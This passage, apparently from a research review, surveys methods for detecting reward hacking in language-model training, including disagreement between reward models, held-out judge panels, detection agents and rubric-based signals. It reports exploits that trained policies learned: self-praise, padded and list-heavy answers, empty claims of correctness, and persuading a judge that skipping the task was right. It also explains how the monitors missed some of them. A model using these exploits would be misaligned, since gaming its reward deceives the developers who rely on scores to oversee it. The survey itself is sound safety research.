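CHERRL can't fairly test the gap as an early warning, because the gap helps to define the onset. The onset of hacking also isn't the same as a fall in the target. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8 and the one trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4. Two of the models that hacked scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the original model but below the one trained without the flaw. Only the self-praising model fell below its starting point, to 36.1. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, all three models that had hacked on the instruction task fell below their starting point.

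Wang and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It has access to the outputs and their training scores but not the clean scores. They compared it with a simpler monitor that examined three answers at each of 16 fixed points in training.

| Planted feature and task | Reference onset | RHDA | Simple monitor |
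|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Answer format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words, medical | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Tone, medical | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 | 454 | missed |

RHDA detected all six cases and dated the onset of hacking with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the answer-format run, where hacking developed gradually. General coding agents with the same logs also found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately, and one placed the last onset at step 158 instead of 460. The simple monitor missed half the cases, and showing it the training scores didn't help. Its alarm at step 332 came 146 steps before the reference onset and looks like a false alarm.

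These delays don't show how quickly RHDA would react during training. It read the logs after the runs had finished, compared early outputs with late ones, and then narrowed down the point of change. A live monitor wouldn't have the late outputs yet. The comparison also included only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate for healthy runs.

### Labelling hacking directly

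Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report false alarms as well as detections in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They ran five training algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and had three experts label 2,156 episodes. Their six detectors together caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

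One detector measures disagreement directly by tracking the correlation between the training reward and the true objective over 50 time steps. It raises an alarm when the correlation drops more than 0.5 below its expected value. Developers who have only proxy measures can't use it, because it requires the true objective during monitoring. A 2026 version of the work, Evaluator Stress Tests, perturbs outputs instead of comparing measures, on the reasoning that a score depends on something other than quality if it moves when only superficial features change.

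The 78.4% figure also depends on how common hacking was among the labelled episodes. If a fifth of them had been hacked, the detectors would have wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the unhacked ones. With the same error rates but only 2% of episodes hacked, 23% of alarms would be correct.

The same problem affects a developer who checks a model at regular intervals. Suppose 1 checkpoint in 20 is bad, and an alarm catches 80% of the bad ones but also sounds for 10% of the good ones. Among 1,000 checkpoints, the alarm sounds for 40 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

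An alarm like this is still useful for deciding which checkpoints to inspect, because a flagged checkpoint is six times as likely to be bad as an average one. But it is a poor reason to stop a run automatically, because if false alarms are independent between checkpoints, a healthy run has a more than 50% chance of triggering at least one by the seventh check.

The developer could require a second alarm from another measure with the same error rates. If the two measures' errors are independent, both alarms go off for an average of 32 of the 50 bad checkpoints and 9.5 of the 950 good ones, so 77% of the joint alarms are correct, but the share of bad checkpoints missed rises from 20% to 36%. If the second measure makes the same mistakes as the first, only 30% of the joint alarms are correct, the same as with one measure.

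### How much the onset varies between runs

Stopping a training run just before the time of onset seen in an earlier run is risky, because onset can vary even between runs that differ only in their random seed. *SimHack* (October 2026) covers 325 training runs on programming problems and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts involve hacking. The researchers ran each of eight training recipes ten times, changing only the random seed. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5%.

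If onset times are normally distributed, an error of that size implies a standard deviation across single runs of very roughly 40% of the median. With a median onset at step 100, about one run in six would reach its onset before step 60. A warning therefore has to be based on data from the run in progress.

SimHack's simulator did better than the five real runs. After learning from ten runs of a smaller model, it predicted the median onset for a larger one with an error of 11.3%. It tracks how likely each problem is to produce a correct answer, a hack or something else, and how each training step changes those probabilities. The researchers also used it to find an order for the training problems that allowed almost twice as much training before the onset. Such a forecast could help a developer choose a safer training recipe, but it can't show when a particular run is going wrong. The onset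 is also a late marker, because it comes only when half of all attempts are hacks.

### Errors that the gold model shares

Gold-model experiments probably make disagreement look more reliable than it is. Let H be the quality people want and g the gold model's error, so the gold score is H + g. The smaller reward models are trained on the gold model's labels, so their scores are roughly H + g + e, where e is their additional error. The experiments count only e as error and include g in the quality.

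Suppose the gold model overvalues long answers. The smaller reward models learn the same bias, and optimization makes the answers longer. The ensemble's scores agree and the gold score rises, so the experiment shows no sign of a problem, even if people dislike the answers. This example is realistic: Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real preferences, partly because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

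The gold score can also err in the opposite direction, falling when people would notice no decline, because strong optimization produces outputs unlike those in the gold model's training data. An alarm would then count as correct in the experiment but would be false by human standards.

A planted flaw avoids part of this problem, since the researchers know what the model is exploiting. But CHERRL's clean score still comes from a language model, and "clean" means only that it doesn't include the planted bonus. An outside judge can also miss the damage, as happened with the self-praising model from the instruction-following task. That model scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted flaw. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the exploits happened to match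 that grader's preferences. The two-point lead may be noise, but anyone who treated Arena-Hard as the true score would have missed the ten-point loss on IFBench.

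## Experiments with reward models trained on the same preferences

There is no gold model for real human preferences, but a developer can train several reward models on them and hold some out. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models, each on half of their crowdworkers' comparisons, and held one out. They did this with language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and with a KL penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

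The two scores stayed close until the run had used about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the held-out one. This disagreement was worse with smaller reward models.

If the two reward models' errors had been independent, a gap should have opened as soon as training began. The long agreement suggests that both models made either few errors on the early outputs or much the same errors. Bai and colleagues couldn't tell which, so they called the experiment inconclusive.

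Crowdworkers compared versions of the language model from different points in a later training run. They found large improvements, but smaller ones than the reward model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the model. A held-out reward model that scored the same single replies would have missed this source of error.

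### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues studied where such differences between reward models come from. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in the random seed, which set each copy's initial weights and its sample of web text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each of three tasks, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

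Two of the three tasks used human preferences. In TL;DR, people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, which used data from Bai and colleagues, they compared an assistant's replies. For the third task, the reward models were trained to predict whether one text follows from another, and these predictions were used to score the factual accuracy of news summaries.

On ordinary test data, the reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on the factual task. The standard deviation among the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points at every size, so a developer would have had little reason to choose one over another based on accuracy.

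They differed more once selection began. In best-of-n, one reward model chose the output and the others scored its choice. These are the average scores for the largest models on TL;DR:

| n | Model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

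At n = 64, the gap is 0.53 against models with different pretraining but only 0.25 against models with the same pretraining. A developer whose held-out reward model has the same pretraining therefore sees less than half of the larger gap.

The gap keeps growing with n, but the held-out score rises in nearly fixed proportion to the training score. With different pretraining, the held-out score gains 76% as much as the training score at n = 4, 16 and 64. In the simple normal model, too, the gap widens while the target improves. For the two smaller sizes on TL;DR, the held-out gain as a percentage of the training gain falls by two or three points between n = 2 and n = 64, which is at most a weak sign of trouble. A stopping rule based on the size of the gap would have ended selection while every held-out score was still rising.

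The reward models also disagreed about which output was best. On the two preference tasks, two models with different pretraining chose the same output out of 16 only 39–45% of the time, compared with 55–70% for models with the same pretraining. Random choices would match 6% of the time. The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the best few of 16 outputs may be almost equally good. The held-out models still scored the chosen output far above an average one, at 2.02 compared with 0.67.

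### Rank correlation during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues then measured how agreement changed during reinforcement learning on TL;DR. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries of each test post from the language model in training. Each reward model ranked the five, and they calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings of every pair of reward models. With five outputs, the correlation is

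1 − S/20,

where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If two reward models differ only in the order of two neighbouring summaries, S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If they swap the best and the worst, S is 32 and the correlation is −0.6.

They averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same pretraining and pairs with different pretraining, and repeated the measurement for several strengths of the KL penalty. The correlation fell during training, most of all when the penalty was weak, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

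This is the most direct measurement of disagreement growing under optimization pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the language model had moved to outputs whose ranking the preference data no longer determined. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A reward model fitted to the language model's earlier outputs is generally no longer the best fit for its new ones, even with unlimited data about the earlier ones.

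But the correlation could also fall because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike, and similar outputs are harder to rank. Suppose two measures each have an error variance of 0.25. If the quality of the five outputs has a variance of 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the variance in quality drops to 0.25 and the errors don't change, the correlation drops to 0.5, although neither measure has become less accurate about any single output. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when their final reward model picked the better reply in 74% of comparisons from their early models but only 67% from their later, better ones. Ranking the new summaries together with some from the starting model would help separate the two explanations.

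The averages also don't show which reward models came to disagree. Only some pairs included the reward model used to train the language model. If the language model had exploited that reward model's flaws, the correlation should have fallen mainly in those pairs, whereas unfamiliar outputs should have lowered it in all pairs.

A low correlation also did not necessarily mean worse summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the final summaries with an even larger T5 reward model that was not used in training. When they cut the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, this score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for language models trained on a single 220-million-parameter reward model, but rose from 1.59 to 1.73 for those trained on a single 3-billion-parameter one. Treating any drop in correlation under a weak penalty as a warning would therefore have been correct for the smaller reward model but,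 on this evidence, wrong for the larger one.

### Pretraining diversity and fine-tuning diversity

If reward models with different pretraining share fewer errors, an ensemble of them should be harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all started from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble started from a separately pretrained one. The table gives the larger reward model's scores on Helpfulness for policies trained against a single reward model of the smallest size or against the average score of an ensemble of them.

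| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under a strong penalty, the single reward model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble hardly differed. As the penalty weakened, the single reward model failed first and the fine-tuning ensemble soon followed, while the pretraining ensemble lost less than a third of its best score. The three methods ranked the same way in best-of-64 on TL;DR with the largest reward models, though the differences were small. The selected summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble.

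Penalizing disagreement between the reward models added little. Taking the plain average of their scores usually worked about as well as, or better than, subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score. Coste and colleagues had obtained better results from such penalties using labels from a gold model.

Reward models built on different companies' base models should vary more than those that differ only in seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma kept different value biases even when the preference data and training settings were identical. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of web text. But Afrin and Shihab point out that different models may still make the same errors on the outputs that optimization reaches.

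### Hacks that whole ensembles reward

Eisenstein and colleagues read the optimized outputs and found five patterns that ensembles had failed to prevent. On Helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data contained lists. After training on the pretraining ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's replies did. On TL;DR, both the summaries and the longest passage they shared with the original post doubled in length. In the factual task, summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers, which left fewer figures to get wrong but also gave the reader less information.

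The researchers also trained a language model on each member separately to find out whether the members shared these preferences. In the factual task, every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and on TL;DR every member led to longer ones. The result for lists was less clear, since only three of the five members pushed the share to about 50%. The other two may have rewarded lists less, so the spread might have given some warning there. The experiment didn't measure the spread on the hacked outputs directly, but if every member rewards a habit when used alone, disagreement among them is unlikely to stop it.

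A larger, held-out reward model trained on the same preferences didn't solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues also prompted PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen the preference data, to compare optimized outputs with the starting model's. PaLM 2 judged each pair eight times in each order, and they took the majority verdict. These comparisons showed more damage from strong reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores had indicated. The larger model had probably learned some of the same errors from the preference data as the reward model used for optimization, so it scored the optimized outputs too highly.

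Whole ensembles can also fail without shared preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that a language model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether each solution was correct. With the Qwen model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

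The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the collapse still happened because the model found formulas that most of the evaluators accepted. Including the correct answer in just 1% of the evaluation prompts prevented most of the damage, so this small amount of outside information helped more than the three additional evaluators.

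### Why reward models extrapolate alike

Ensembles tend to capture uncertainty well for close decisions but poorly for examples far from their training data. The Bradley–Terry formula partly explains why. Suppose one reward model scores answer A one point below answer B and another scores it one point above. The probabilities that people prefer A are then 27% and 73%. If the models instead score A four and six points above B, they still differ by two points, but the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.8%, so both models are nearly certain even though both may be wrong.

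Strong optimization leads to such one-sided cases by exaggerating whatever the reward models have in common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the answers people prefer in preference datasets tend to be longer, so any reward model trained on them can learn to reward length. Suppose three reward models add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points per extra hundred words. All three then give the longer answer a larger bonus. If the outputs differ mainly in length, the rank correlation between the reward models approaches 1, so exploiting length would increase their agreement.

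Subtracting the standard deviation from the average leaves a bonus of 0.84 points per hundred words, so training still favours longer answers. A penalty of half the variance grows faster than the bonus, but each extra word still raises the score until an answer is 3,750 words too long.

Other features can work the same way. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models also tend to favour lists, jargon and broad, vague statements. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain, because lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. The reward models may have learned to favour lists in pretraining, or through another feature that often accompanies them.

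For such hacks, comparing outputs with the preference data is a better check than comparing reward models. On TL;DR, people preferred slightly longer summaries, but the optimized summaries were far longer than either the preferred or the rejected ones. A developer can plot length, lists or copied text during training without a second reward model. But it is hard to know which features to plot in advance, and Eisenstein and colleagues chose theirs after reading the outputs.

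The training score can also reveal an unusual output. Bai and colleagues noticed that some of their models answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These models' harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the preference data, while their helpfulness scores were ordinary.

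### Tests with newer and larger reward models

No later study appears to have repeated the full design with larger models, probably because it requires pretraining several language models from scratch, but several recent experiments test parts of the design. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, 2025) trained ten reward models in the same way on one 2-billion-parameter base. The ten models gave widely varying scores to one ordinary answer about who created Superman, though some of that variation could come from arbitrary offsets between the models.

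*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, which differed only in their seeds, with a single reward model made by merging several specialized parts. The merged model generally reached higher gold scores. However, the 13-billion-parameter gold model learned from the same human preferences as the reward models under test, so it may have missed shared hacks, as Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward model did.

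Sahoo and colleagues found that, among their three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model, the one whose answers lay closest to the reward models' training data produced the most disagreement. This doesn't fit the idea that disagreement comes from outputs far from the training data, but three versions provide only weak evidence.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test on larger models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data in different orders and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. On ordinary outputs, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement gave almost no information about quality. They then trained a language model to write answers that the first reward model scored above average and the second scored very low.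 The correlation on those answers was −0.70.

So when two reward models disagree strongly, the low score is usually right. But the search was designed to find such disagreements, and ordinary overoptimization seldom produced them. At least 93% of the answers from the search scored above average on the first reward model and extremely low on the gold model. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a language model on the first reward model for three times the optimal duration, fewer than 3% of its answers fit that pattern. Most of the others were still good, with small quirks such as excessive formatting.

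The same kind of search also found bad answers that leading reward models overrate. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and one with 340 billion to answers without punctuation. These tricks worked weakly or not at all on the other reward models, so even very large ones make different errors, which comparing their scores can reveal. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that every reward model overrates.

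## Experiments with held-out judges from other model families

Reward models trained on the same preferences share some mistakes, so a developer can hold out judges that other companies built from other data. Several teams tried this in 2026, mostly with rubric rewards. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about blood counts in pregnancy, one criterion might require the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass. A language model, the training verifier, checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it credits divided by the total weight. If three criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier credits the first two, the answer scores 0.8.

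In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (the policy) on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 evaluation prompts during training, but the training never used the panel's grades. The policy could exploit only the verifiers' natural mistakes, whereas in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues planted flaws in the verifiers.

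Each member of the panel matched the majority verdict of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, but the members agreed less well with people. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, they scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, scored about 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, scored 80 in both. These scores are a reason to trust the panel over the weak verifier, but not over the strong one.

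### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of a rising training score was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier rejected for the policy at the start of a stretch of training but credited at the end. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three panel judges reject.

Suppose the verifier newly credits 20 criteria. All three judges reject 8 of them, two judges reject another 3, and at least two accept the remaining 9. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is 8/20, or 40%. A majority vote would give 11/20, or 55%. The unanimity rule therefore makes the estimate conservative, but it also means that one judge's mistaken acceptance is enough to keep a verifier error out of the count. GPT-5.4 may make such mistakes because it comes from OpenAI, as both training verifiers do, and may share their errors.

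The rate doesn't include losses. If the policy also stopped meeting 15 criteria that it had really met before, the panel's score would fall but the rate would still be 40%.

| Subject and verifier | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
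| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The middle column comes from a test on the untrained policy's answers, with the panel's majority as the standard. It ranks the four runs in the same order as the exploitation rates. Before training began, a developer could therefore have learned which runs were most at risk by checking the verifier against better judges on ordinary answers. The exploitation rate also shows the climb under the weak verifier.

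Random verifier errors would produce some false credits even without hacking. The flatter rates under the strong verifier give a rough idea of that baseline.

The rate also climbed for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In medicine under GPT-4o-mini, it again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, so their answers were better, but they collected just as much false credit.

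### Disagreement before the peak

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. All scores below are out of 100.

| Step | HealthBench, weak verifier | Panel's score, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
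| 100 | 25.5 | 33.2 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 36.5 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 31.6 |

Under the weak verifier, the HealthBench score rose 7.8 points to a peak at step 200, then fell 1.5 points. (The paper describes the loss as a quarter of the gain, but its scores show a loss of about a fifth.) The weak verifier's own score kept rising through the last checkpoint.

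Disagreement appeared well before this peak. The exploitation rate was already 39% at the first checkpoint, about twice the strong verifier's level, and rose by another 26 points over 475 steps. If the rise was steady, about 11 of those points came before step 200.

But most of the improvement came after the rate was first high. A developer who stopped at step 50 would have missed about 60% of the eventual gain on HealthBench. A fixed threshold would work even less well for the science run, where the rate started at 63%, almost where medicine's ended, and the panel's score still rose from 30.2 to 35.7 over the next 250 steps.

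The panel's score gave no early warning of the decline. It peaked at step 250, or possibly at step 350, where it was practically the same. HealthBench, the outside benchmark, peaked slightly earlier. The differences are too small to establish the order, but nothing suggests that the score from three excellent judges began to fall before the HealthBench score did.

### Judges that share a rubric share its omissions

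In the strong verifier's medical run, the exploitation rate stayed low, and the HealthBench score rose and stayed up. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel's three models to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, first with the rubric and then without it. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

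The conflict persisted even when the judges were unanimous. On 195 of the 500 prompts, all three judges preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric and the original policy when they didn't. Someone relying only on the judges' agreement would have been confident in opposite conclusions, depending on whether the judges had the rubric.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy higher for completeness (5.6 versus 4.6) but lower for factual correctness (4.0 versus 4.9), conciseness (2.8 versus 5.7) and overall quality (3.9 versus 4.9). This is partly because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalizes errors or unwanted content. Over the run, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers satisfied more criteria but also contained more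 false claims.

Here the policy's outputs satisfied the rubric without misleading the verifier, and the panel's scores agreed with the verifier's because both used the same rubric.

Even without a rubric, the judges applied a standard that favours the original model's shorter answers. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Part of the conflict may therefore be a real trade-off between completeness and brevity. The drop in factual correctness is harder to excuse, though no doctors compared the two sets of answers.

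The pattern held in all four runs and was worse with the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The conflict was milder on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 while the benchmark's own score rose by almost half. HealthBench also relies on criteria, and about three quarters of their weight rewards the presence of content, so its score isn't a neutral check either.

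If the judges without the rubric were right, neither the low exploitation rate nor the rising benchmark showed the harm. Grading a sample both with and without the rubric would have revealed it, and doing so requires no additional models.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of leading models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. (It isn't a gap between two measures of quality.) They put the rubric's criteria into the policy's instructions and let it write an answer. They then calculate how probable that answer is for the same policy with the criteria and without them. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the signal is

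Δ = ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.4 with it, Δ is −0.5. As the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the criteria in front of it, Δ rises towards zero.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and they were. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model's answers at 75 with the rubric and 25 without it. Later in training, answers written with the rubric scored between 79 and 83.

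Across the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak verifier, Δ and the panel's score both began to fall midway through training while the training score kept climbing, which is better evidence than the correlation. Under the strong verifier, Δ kept rising.

In the medical runs with the weak verifier, Δ and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, at steps 250 and 200 respectively. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, Δ peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. The checkpoints with the highest Δ were at most 0.13 points below the peak panel score. Those with the highest training score were between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it, so the decline that these methods are meant to prevent was fairly small.

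One clear advantage of Δ over disagreement is that it doesn't depend on a second judge having different blind spots from the first. It also takes little extra work, since the developer already has the policy. But Δ misses everything the rubric omits. Under the strong verifier, Δ kept improving while the judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model. Like a held-out score, Δ shows when training has started to make the model worse but doesn't predict it in advance. Each configuration had only one training run, so Δ's false-alarm rate is still unknown.

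### One stronger judge every 20 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to questions from outside the training set.

In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from Claude and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points over the run. In science, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with an older policy and a different held-out judge, although both studies involve Scale AI and use the same weak verifier.

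Yang and colleagues look for Claude's score to start falling while GPT-4o-mini's rises. They do not interpret the size of the gap between the two scores, because a fixed bias in either judge would change it. Their results in medicine support this caution, since applying their remedy to the smallest model raised Claude's late score from 16.3 to 18.0 but also widened the gap slightly, from 50.0 to 50.7.

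They acknowledge that the downturn isn't proof either, because a judge's errors can change as the policy changes. A judge that scores long answers lower would produce the same downward curve if the answers kept growing. They therefore checked which criteria GPT-4o-mini had given too much credit for, and found that answers from late in training relied on templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

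A developer would notice a steeper decline sooner. In science the decline averaged about one point per measurement, which should show up within a few readings. In medicine it was less than 0.2 points, so ordinary noise could hide it for a hundred steps or more.

That delay matters less than it seems to if the developer saves checkpoints. The remedy, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, barely changed the peak in medicine (31.5% with half the criteria dropped) and mainly slowed the later decline. A developer who waited until step 600 and then went back to step 240 would have lost only computing time. A held-out judge can therefore be useful for choosing a checkpoint even if it detects the decline late, as long as it locates the peak correctly.

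### Judges of similar size, fooled to different depths

A held-out judge helps only if the outputs that fool the training judge don't fool it too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GSM8K mathematics problems to measure how far judges from different families can be fooled. The judges decided whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters, trained separately against three judges of similar size. Before training, the policy solved 33% of the test problems.

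| Training judge | Solutions accepted, before and after | Problems solved after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47%, 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60%, 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59%, 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

The fooled fraction is (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀), where F₀ and F are the shares of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and late in training. For OLMo these were 27% and 89%, so the share rose by 85% of the most it could have risen. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were typically fluent solutions with one mistake. One that the Qwen judge accepted was correct up to the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

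The three judges differ far more under pressure than in ordinary use, where their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was fairly similar. That is encouraging for panels, since one judge may still score an answer correctly when another is fooled. But Wang trained against each judge alone and didn't test whether answers that fooled one would fool the others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that panels should be tested for this, because judges from different families can still share a bias toward wordy or familiar phrasing.

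In 33 of 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the policy's training answers peaked, so an alarm at that level would usually have been early, though it would require correct answers or a very reliable second judge. In the cases that Wang checked, however, most of the rise in accuracy came from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently. When it gave its single most likely answer to new problems, no pairing of policy and judge gained more than about four percentage points on average. Because training improved the policy so little, the best time to stop was close to the beginning.

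### A held-out judge that was fooled too

The worst outcome for a developer is a held-out judge that gives the hack a high score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, trained policies against those judges, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results. Policies trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the familiar split, with the training score near its maximum and the held-out score falling. When the judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose almost to the maximum.

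The researchers read more than 100 answers from one policy and found that they were bad because the policy consistently avoided the task and used the answer to persuade the judge that avoiding it was correct. On a separate benchmark with a different grading method, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

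This is a serious failure for disagreement as a warning sign, though the experiment did not quite test independent judges. The Qwen judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, and when Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, the disagreement returned. GPT-4.1 also comes from the same company as GPT-OSS-120B. A judge's model family is therefore a poor guide to its independence, and a developer should ask which models the judge learned from. The only unusual pattern in the scores was that the held-out score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which would be a good time to read some answers.

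### Disagreement as a filter during training

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) put two judges from different companies in the training loop. When the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount, the method gives that answer the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from it.

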